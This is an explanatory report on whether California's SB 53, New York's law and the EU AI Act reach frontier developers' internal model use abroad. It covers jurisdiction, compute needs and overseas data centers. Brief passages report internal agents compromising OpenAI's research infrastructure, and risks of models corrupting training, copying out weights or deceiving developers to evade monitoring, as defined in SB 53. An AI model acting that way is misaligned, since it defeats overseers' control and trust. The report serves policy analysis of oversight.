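# Whether AI laws reach a developer's internal use of its own models in other countries

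## Internal AI workloads and the three kinds of jurisdiction

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's and New York's laws on such companies cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers earn money by letting outsiders use their models, and most AI regulation developed around the release of models. But developers also run the models themselves to write software, carry out experiments and help train the next model. Internal use, or internal deployment, means running a model only for the developer's own staff or systems. The computers can be in a different state, or on a different continent, from the people who rely on them. Whether a law still applies then depends on its wording, the limits of the lawmaker's authority and what officials can do about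 a breach.

### What developers do with their own models

An internal workload may be a training run, which produces a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model; whoever holds a copy can run it), or inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. Agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools, now account for a great deal of inference inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's research organization. Before June 2026, the agents there ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The agents wrote research code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. They did very little high-level planning, and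 people still decided what to pursue and what to release. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind these measures of activity, but activity is the right measure for a question about location because every agent-hour ran on a computer somewhere.

Developers usually have a model in house well before the public can use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and even then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

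Internal use can also be permanent, as Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and this may become more common. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People there were debating whether to stop releasing the best models and keep them for internal use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the essayist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecasts, based on the companies' incentives, that the gap between internal and public models will widen. He argues that release requires misuse filters, interfaces and legal review, and that a company racing to build the next model would rather spend that effort on the race.

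Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems available exclusively within the organization that built them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. Developers keep using a model internally after it goes on sale, but from then on only the second definition can cover it.

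### Why legislators care

The versions of a model that staff use often have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal agents that can read proprietary code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Delaney and colleagues say the danger could come from a model that misbehaves on its own initiative or an employee who misuses it. Either could corrupt the training of the next model, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or copy the weights out of the company.

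Some of this has already happened without any model being released. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a new law requiring a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use during the wait, arguing that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less with building its successor. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills instead lean toward keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Either version of the waiting period would regulate work done entirely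 within one company's data centers, so the location of those data centers would matter as soon as the law took effect.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper read the main American and European texts of 2025 on frontier AI: the EU AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York statutes, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these texts treat internal use.

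One problem is unclear scope. The federal bill defines deploying a model as giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying without complying does not apply to a model used only inside the company. The two state laws call for a review of risks before a developer uses a model "extensively" internally, but they do not define "extensively". Scope is hard to set partly because a model that speeds up work on its successor is both a working tool and a research project, and a rule broad enough to cover all such work would also burden ordinary research.

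Another gap comes from assessing a system only once when it keeps changing. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it slightly and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, yet each change may be too small to report under the company's own criteria. The quarterly reports that both states require eventually cover these changes, but they contain summaries rather than the underlying test results.

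Finally, regulators lack information about internal models. They can learn about a released model from customers' complaints and outside researchers' tests, but a model used only internally leaves almost no such evidence. According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator needs facts about a model's size and use to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel anyone to supply those facts until it has jurisdiction.

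Voluntary access is only a partial solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep useful information from other developers. The public learned that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, as Scripps News put it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But a regulator with only the published version could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

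Moving the work abroad has little effect on the problem of outdated assessments, because models change just as fast there. But it can worsen the problems of unclear scope and missing information. A regulator that was already unsure whether research counts as "use" must also ask whether anything the law covers took place on its territory. It may also lose some of its few sources of information. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable witnesses to a violation, but the home state's whistleblower protections may not cover employees of a foreign subsidiary.

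Developers might move work to escape a rule. Kwon and Casper predict that companies will arrange their activities to keep the advantages of internal use, though this is not a finding. There is some evidence that computing work can shift quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments. The following week, the computing capacity going to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. However, OpenAI imposed this restriction itself, and the work moved between models rather than between countries.

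### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Jurisdiction means legal authority, and lawyers divide it into three powers that do not always go together.

A legislature's power to make rules determines whose conduct its laws may govern. California's legislature uses this power when it requires a company headquartered in San Francisco to write a safety plan for its models.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. A California court can hear a claim that the San Francisco company never wrote the plan, but it may have to dismiss the same claim against the company's Malaysian subsidiary if the subsidiary has no dealings with California.

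Enforcement jurisdiction determines where officials may act. A California inspector cannot enter a data center in Malaysia and copy its records without Malaysia's consent, even if the statute clearly covers them.

A government may have the right to make a rule but no means of enforcing it where the activity takes place. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about data centers, arguing that a legal claim over one becomes control only with enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and international agreements. A government has more control when the company keeps its head office and money in that government's country, because a court there can put pressure on the parent company without sending anyone overseas.

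### The links that justify a law's reach

A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to conduct outside the territory of the body that made it. To give a law this reach, a lawmaker needs some link to the conduct.

The clearest basis for jurisdiction is territory, which covers any part of the work done inside the regulating state. The next clearest is effects within that state. If a model running in Malaysia broke into a hospital's computers in Los Angeles, California could cite the harm as grounds for jurisdiction. Richardson and colleagues, following a standard restatement of American foreign relations law, treat substantial effects as part of the territorial principle rather than as a separate one. Effects are an awkward basis for rules on internal use because such rules mostly aim to prevent future harm, so a lawmaker has to argue from risk.

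Nationality lets a country regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. But the developer, its foreign subsidiary and the data center's operator may each have a different nationality, so it can be hard to say which company counts. Richardson and colleagues studied the operators of a sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value, and 56 percent among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, investment is a proxy for computing capacity, and more than a third of the value had no identifiable operator. Even so, a developer that rents computers overseas may well rent them from an American firm, which gives the US government a second company to regulate. The closest equivalent to nationality for a US state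 is whether a company is incorporated or headquartered there.

The third kind of jurisdiction is based on market access. A government can set conditions for selling on its territory, and foreign companies accept them to reach its customers. The EU AI Act relies heavily on this. Market access is the least useful of the three for regulating a model that stays internal permanently, because the developer never offers that model for sale.

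These links overlap, and several governments can claim authority over the same building. The same problem arises between U.S. states, since a California inspector has no more right to enter a data center in Texas than one in Malaysia. The two situations differ in other ways because the federal Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business in another, but also generally obliges Texas courts to honor a California court's judgment. The interstate case is probably also more common. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity.

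### Four cases and an order of questions

Four fact patterns cover most of the ways in which internal work can end up outside a regulator's territory.

| Case | Where the model runs | Who does what | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Abroad | The company, its decisions and the staff using the model are in California | Everything the staff ask the model to produce |
| Foreign affiliate | Abroad | A foreign subsidiary trains and runs the model with its own staff abroad | Results only, which go to the parent |
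| Shared output | Outside New York and the EU | Staff in New York and Dublin work with what the model produces | The outputs those staff use |
| Later release | Abroad | The developer uses the model internally for some months | The model itself, on release in the US and the EU |

In the remote-use case, only the computers are outside California, so the state keeps strong links through territory and headquarters. Both links are weaker in the foreign-affiliate case. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a common owner with it, and the law ordinarily treats it as a separate person with its own nationality. In the shared-output case, the argument for jurisdiction depends on whether using a model's output in a place counts as using the model there. Later release gives regulators a market link, but only after months of internal use, so it remains unclear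 whether any duty applied during those months.

The first question in each case is what the developer moved abroad. "We run it in Malaysia" may mean that only the chips are there, or that the weights, staff and legal entity are there too. The second question is whether the law's text covers what remains. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, US courts read a statute as covering only domestic conduct unless its text clearly provides otherwise. A case can end there, without the court deciding how far the lawmaker's authority extends. If the text does cover the conduct, the third question is whether the lawmaker has authority over it, given the links above and any constitutional limits. Enforcement comes last, because a company must still obey a valid law that is hard to enforce. A developer whose records are beyond an inspector's reach may still have to report what they contain.

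## What can be run abroad and what stays at home

An internal workload has at least eight parts, and a developer can move most of them separately. In the remote-use case, for example, the computing, a copy of the weights and some data are abroad, while the researchers, managers and head office remain at home.

### The parts of a workload

| Part | How easily it moves | Link that may remain at home |
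|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly, because new ones need a site and power | Nationality, if a home company operates the site |
| Model weights | In minutes | The original copy, and the developer's ownership |
| Data | In hours or days | Code and files at home that the model reads or changes |
| Staff giving instructions | One person at a time | Territory, for everyone who stays |
| Managers deciding | Rarely | Headquarters |
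| Logs | In minutes | The parent company's control over them |
| Legal owner | A subsidiary needs only paperwork | The parent's ownership of the subsidiary |
| Money | Quickly | Revenue, bank accounts and other assets at home |

Weights, data and logs are computer files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 13 minutes. Training data is larger. Models process text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters in English, so 15 trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes and would take about 13 hours to transfer. A developer that limits outgoing traffic to guard against theft would need longer, but neither transfer is a serious obstacle.

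Some data is hard to move because people at home are still using it. Suppose an agent runs on computers in Malaysia but edits code on a server in California. Its changes take effect in California, which gives the state a territorial argument for applying its law even though no model runs there. The developer could move the code too, but then its Californian engineers would have to work on a foreign server. Logs, the records of what the agents did, are easier to move because a company can store them anywhere and read them from anywhere. Whether a regulator can obtain logs held abroad is a separate enforcement question.

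Developers rarely ship their own chips overseas and instead rent new ones there, often from a cloud company. Richardson and colleagues point out that an American cloud company could keep records for the US government, check what a developer claims about its computing, and enforce rules. Comparing American and Chinese operators by investment, they found only American ones in 26 countries and only Chinese ones in eight. Using chips overseas also involves a second government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host country may have lawful powers to make a company hand over data or change how it operates, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests.

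Staff are harder to move than files because they can refuse to go, although some already work abroad. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* reports that OpenAI has called London the home of its largest international research hub. A researcher there who runs a model on chips in Texas is the reverse of the remote-use case, because the user is abroad and the computing is in the United States. Managers are fewer, but they matter more to the legal argument. If executives in San Francisco choose what a foreign subsidiary trains, the decision is made in California, even if the subsidiary has its own directors and holds its own meetings.

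Even inside the United States, a developer may not own the chips it uses. Stargate is the data center program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. At its New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. A law that puts duties on the developer would therefore apply to OpenAI, while one that puts them on the owner of the chips would apply to Oracle. Abroad, a third company is often involved, because a local company builds the data center.

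OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Foreign shareholders do not by themselves make OpenAI a foreign company, and American courts can still reach its American revenue and assets.

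### Two calculations

How easily a workload moves depends mostly on how many chips it needs in one place. Two rough calculations show how much that number differs between training and inference.

The first is a training run of 10^26 operations, the California and New York threshold. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 4x10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022. Together they would do 4x10^19 operations per second and finish the run in about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site would need 140 megawatts. This estimate assumes that nothing breaks and that every chip works on the one run, and it leaves out the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

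The figures for newer hardware are different but on the same scale. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) cites an estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 196 megawatts, or about 236 with cooling and other overheads. But each chip does more than twice as much work per second as an H100, so the run would take two weeks or less.

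A run at the legal threshold is also smaller than the largest runs today. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs in mid-2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same 100,000 H100s more than nine months. To finish in 29 days, it would need a million H100s and 1.4 gigawatts.

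The second calculation, for internal inference, assumes 5,000 chips, each producing 500 tokens per second across all its requests. Together they produce 2.5 million tokens per second, enough to serve 50,000 agents at once if each agent needs 50 tokens per second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, this takes 7 megawatts, a twentieth of what the training run needs.

The weakest assumption is 500 tokens per chip, because a very large model, or one working through long documents, produces fewer. At 100 tokens per chip, the same 5,000 chips would serve 10,000 agents. At OpenAI's mid-August rate of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, 10,000 agents running through the working day would be enough for a research staff of about 3,200. OpenAI's rate was rising quickly, so these figures will become outdated, but a developer could double or triple the size of the site and still need far less power than for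 training.

Internal inference is therefore much easier to place abroad than a frontier training run. A developer could rent 5,000 chips in an existing data center and leave when the lease ended. A training run needs one of the few sites with enough chips and power, or a new one that takes years to build.

Brookings seems to rank training and inference the other way round, describing training as far less dependent on location, because it compares them by distance from the user. Customers notice a delay when they are waiting for an answer, so companies run inference for them nearby, whereas no one is waiting on a training run. Internal agents are more like training in this respect. A signal takes about a fifth of a second to travel from California to Southeast Asia and back, which hardly matters when an agent works for an hour before anyone reads the result.

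Security is a better reason to keep inference at home. Every site that runs a model holds a copy of its weights, and Brookings lists theft of weights and sabotage among the risks of running research inference overseas. A developer would least want to lose its newest internal model. OpenAI's decision in August to confine Astra to higher-security research environments suggests that the most capable models may be the last to go abroad, even though they are technically easy to move.

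### Training at several sites

A developer that cannot find 140 megawatts at one site can split a training run across several. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one company coordinates it, and decentralised training when volunteers or independent companies contribute chips without a central coordinator. Only distributed training is relevant to a frontier developer's internal work. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data center, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were.

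The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange updates so that all the copies match again before training continues. This exchange is the difficult part, because chips in distant buildings lack the extremely fast network that chips in a single building share. Newer methods let the sites exchange updates much less often, in some cases cutting the traffic by a factor of 500. One startup used them to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, exchanging updates only every 38 minutes.

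If the overhead of these exchanges is ignored, five sites of 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts each could do the illustrative run in the same 29 days. That could make training easier to move abroad, but the models trained across continents were far smaller than frontier models and, as of July 2025, scored worse than similar models trained in the usual way. The large developers' runs probably used fast dedicated links, and Kryś and colleagues expected such runs to spread over unused fiber-optic cable within the United States. Splitting a run between nearby states such as Texas and Oklahoma is a much smaller step than splitting it between the United States and Abu Dhabi.

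Later stages of training are easier to split between countries. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, so a developer could do it on rented chips abroad and send only the scored attempts home. The foreign site would be both running a model and helping to train one, which would be hard to classify under any law that treats use and development differently.

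Kryś and colleagues also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that each sees a workload too small to report. This gets around a rule applied to one data center at a time, but it should not get around a law based on the total operations that went into a model, wherever they took place. To calculate that total, however, a regulator would have to learn about every site. Splitting a run across a border also leaves a territorial link to both countries, since part of the training happened in each and, with data parallelism, a full copy of the weights ends up in each.

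### What American developers have built abroad

The largest computing sites are still mostly in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. It adds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. American developers have announced large overseas projects, but few have opened.

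The biggest is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The first phase is 200 megawatts, with roughly 100,000 GB300 chips. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that G42 expected this phase to start during 2026 but had given no date. In mid-November, it was still due only by the end of the year.

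The partners describe Stargate UAE as a service for the country. Converge Digest lists its purposes as fast inference for users in the region, scientific discovery and AI for industries such as energy. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. These descriptions don't mention OpenAI's own research. But once the first phase opens, it would have enough chips for the training run calculated above, so lack of capacity would not prevent a run over the legal threshold there.

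War has made the later phases less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes a revised plan to spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus over several sites, some underground. G42 said the work was going ahead as planned.

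In Norway, OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to be an anchor customer at a site in Narvik run by Nscale, a British cloud company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) put the planned capacity at 230 megawatts initially, with another 290 to follow. OpenAI wanted about half of the initial capacity, Quartz (2026) reported, but never closed the deal. Microsoft took the space instead, renting 30,000 additional Nvidia chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Those chips may not be running for some time. On November 23, 2026, Teige (2026), in *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI*, described an Nvidia partner in northern Norway as still preparing to install tens of thousands of processors.

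Stargate UK was much smaller. OpenAI planned to put 8,000 chips in northeast England, rising to as many as 31,000, to provide "sovereign compute", computers on which British organizations could process sensitive data without sending it abroad. It paused the project in April 2026, before any of it opened. Nscale was a partner here too. In October, Røise (2026) reported in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* that Microsoft had withdrawn as the main customer of another Nscale project, the company's first UK data center, after repeated delays.

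Only about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips Nscale had under contract were active at the end of August, according to figures from its filing for a stock market listing reported in EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Anthropic is one of Nscale's two largest customers, with agreements worth up to about $44.6 billion. Nscale is British, but the chips Anthropic will rent from it are in West Virginia.

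India has no site comparable to these, but it is a plausible next location. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank India fifth among countries by the returns a data center would earn there. India would rank second if its projects were finished a year sooner.

None of these projects gives public evidence that an American frontier developer runs internal workloads at a dedicated site abroad. This is limited reassurance, because the 5,000 chips in the inference calculation would fit into a small part of an ordinary cloud data center. They would also have fitted into the first stage of Stargate UK, the smallest of the three projects. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large sites accounts for roughly 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is in places that attract much less attention, and developers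 do not generally publish where their jobs run.

### Why they build abroad

Developers have had strong reasons unrelated to AI law to look overseas. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centers in different countries and found that the most important factor was how soon a site could get power and start running. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. The UAE and the United States rank highest largely because they build fastest, though an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the UAE to fourth.

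Building data centers in the United States may be getting harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and another survey in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Some counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several state legislatures are considering doing the same. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, investment and easier permits. Companies do go abroad to escape regulation in this sense, but the rules they escape govern land and power and would apply to any data center, whether or not it had anything to do with AI safety.

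No public evidence shows a developer moving internal work out of the United States to avoid a safety law. In the nearest thing to a documented case involving AI regulation, British law helped keep a US developer's project out of Britain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would go ahead with the paused project once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as British copyright rules for AI.

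Judging by the costs, the first developer to move work abroad to avoid an AI law seems more likely to move internal use of its models than training. Moving a 100-megawatt training site to avoid a reporting duty would cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars if it lost a year by doing so. Renting a few thousand chips abroad to run internal agents involves no construction and little delay, so a developer might do it to avoid even a modest regulatory burden.

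Several American technology executives have proposed data centers in space, but AGSI does not expect them to supply capacity on the scale AI companies need in the near term. These data centers would still be subject to national law, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. Their owners would have less choice of country than shipowners often have, because the Registration Convention of 1975 requires the registering country to be one that launched the object, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. A satellite that an American company launched from Florida would normally be registered in the United States, which would put it under federal jurisdiction but would not settle whether California's law applied to it.

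## Whether California's and New York's laws follow the work out of state

The California and New York statutes regulate internal use more explicitly than the other texts Kwon and Casper compared. The two statutes share most of their wording but differ on territory. California's act has no clause on where a developer must train or run a model, while New York's covers only models with some connection to the state. A developer that moves its computing to Malaysia would therefore need a different argument against applying each law.

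### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can be a frontier developer without selling the model or finishing its training.

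Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use is not deployment, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report.

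Other duties do cover internal use. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The act lists ten subjects for the framework, three of which concern internal work. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around human oversight.

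Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. An unused copy of the weights on a foreign server could therefore count as a source of catastrophic risk.

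Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This provision doesn't itself require an assessment, but the developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks. A framework limited to American data centers would probably not comply, because it has to apply to the developer's frontier models and the act makes no exception for models abroad. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

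Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report form covers whether the incident involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This kind of incident could happen entirely on a company's own servers, so it may matter most for internal use.

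Finally, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not misstate whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Nearly all of these are duties to write something, send it to someone or tell the truth. The exception is the duty to follow the framework, which may require action at a data center. SB 53 doesn't prohibit any internal use or require developers to get approval before starting it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

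Nothing in the act limits these duties to companies based in California or models trained there. For this reason, the law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that SB 53 "may have extraterritorial application". Another firm, Cooley, notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside the state.

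### An overtime case and a reporting duty

The most useful guide to this presumption is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011). Oracle, then headquartered in California, employed instructors to train its customers. Three of them lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked mainly in their home states, but between 2001 and 2004 they also worked in California, one for 20 days, one for 74 and one for 110. For years, Oracle paid its instructors no overtime because it had classified them as teachers, whom the overtime laws exempt.

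The court sided with the instructors on their work in California. It held that the state's overtime law covers full days and weeks worked there, wherever the worker lives.

They lost on the work they had done in other states. They argued that Oracle had broken federal overtime law on that work and was therefore liable under California's unfair competition law, which allows claims over business practices that other laws make illegal. The court presumed that the legislature had not meant the unfair competition law to apply to events outside California. A statute's language can overcome this presumption, as can a reasonable inference from its purpose, subject matter or history, but the court found neither in the unfair competition law.

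Oracle had decided mainly at its California headquarters that the instructors were exempt. The court held that this was not enough for the claims to succeed, because adopting a mistaken pay policy is not illegal unless the employer then fails to pay wages when they are due. The court left open whether the claims could have succeeded if Oracle had paid the instructors from California, since the agreed facts did not cover the place of payment.

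A court following *Sullivan* would identify the act that SB 53 makes unlawful and then ask where it happened. For most of the duties, this favors California, because the unlawful act is failing to publish a document or send one to a California office. If a San Francisco developer never sends its quarterly summary, the failure happens in California, where its staff should have written the summary and the state should have received it. The model's location affects what belongs in the summary, but not where the developer broke the law.

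California has an even stronger case for applying its law to false statements made in the state. The instructors had relied on two earlier cases in which California law protected customers in other states, but the California Supreme Court distinguished them because the companies in those cases had made their fraudulent statements in California. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999), the court had similarly allowed investors to sue over market manipulation even if the stock trades took place outside California, as FindLaw explains.

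A developer could reply that a duty to report on a data center in Malaysia regulates what happens in Malaysia, because the company has to test models and keep records there before it can write the report. It could cite the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020), which also concerned a duty to produce a document, the itemized wage statement that California requires employers to give workers. Pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but worked mostly in airspace outside it wanted United, which is based in Illinois, to give them statements that met California's rules. The court tied the duty to the location of the work, holding that the workers were entitled to such statements if they worked principally in California or, for crews who did not work mostly in any one state, if California was their base of operations.

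*Ward* helps a developer less than it first appears to. A wage statement is for a particular worker, so it makes sense to ask where that worker is based, but the summaries under SB 53 inform state officials about dangers that could reach California from anywhere. Even if a court applied the *Ward* test, it might well find that agents taking all their instructions from San Francisco had their base of operations there.

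The presumption is a bigger problem for the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a framework promises that two people will approve any copying of unreleased weights, and technicians at a rented site in Malaysia copy them without approval. The breach happened in Malaysia. California could argue that managers in San Francisco failed to put the control in place, but that failure looks much like the decision made at headquarters in *Sullivan*. If the company had also said publicly that it was following its framework, the state would do better to sue over the false statement.

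California could also try to overcome the presumption entirely. SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill dozens of people, whether or not any of them are in California, and files that a developer can send abroad in minutes. It also says that it should be construed liberally. But California lawmakers have used express language when they wanted a law to apply elsewhere. *Sullivan* gives the example of workers' compensation, which covers people hired in California and injured outside it. SB 53 has no such language, and a general instruction to construe it liberally may not be enough.

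A California court would probably apply the reporting and truthfulness duties to a California company's internal use abroad, and it could do so without deciding whether SB 53 applies extraterritorially. The argument is much weaker for a developer headquartered in Seattle or Paris, because its staff's failure to write the summary would have happened there, and only the office that should have received it would be in California. The state would need to rely more on the act's purpose and would probably also face constitutional objections.

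### A model that only a subsidiary trained

A developer could instead have a foreign subsidiary do the training. SB 53 mentions affiliates only in its $500 million revenue test, so it is unclear what duties a parent company in San Francisco has for a model that its Malaysian subsidiary trained and ran with the subsidiary's own staff.

On a narrow reading, the parent has no duties for that model. The duties concern a developer's own frontier models, and this model belongs to the subsidiary, which trained it and which the law ordinarily treats as a separate person. Lawmakers defined "affiliate" but used the word in only one place, so a court could infer that they left it out elsewhere on purpose. The California Supreme Court drew this kind of inference in *Ward*, when United wanted it to read an extra exemption into the wage-statement law. The legislature had included several similar exemptions,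 which strongly suggested to the court that the omission was intentional.

The subsidiary would still be covered on this reading. It trained the model, and its parent's revenue counts toward the $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer even if it has never had revenue of its own. The text would require it to publish a framework and send summaries to California. But the presumption would be strongest here, because the company, its staff and its computers are all abroad, and any failure to report would happen there too.

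On a broad reading, the parent is also a frontier developer of this model. The definition includes a person who "initiated the training of" a model, and that person does not need to own or run the computers. If executives in San Francisco planned the run, supplied the code and data, and paid for the chips, they arguably initiated it. This reading would also avoid the problem in *Sullivan*, where the headquarters decision was not the unlawful act. The decision here makes the parent a frontier developer, and the unlawful act is the parent's later failure to report from California.

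The broad reading fits the act's purpose better, since the narrow one would let a developer escape its duties by setting up another company. Even on the broad reading, approving a subsidiary's annual budget may not count as initiating a training run, and a subsidiary with its own research program would have a good argument that it made the decision itself. Much would depend on emails, board minutes and contracts showing who planned the run. A run above the threshold costs so much that the parent would probably be involved.

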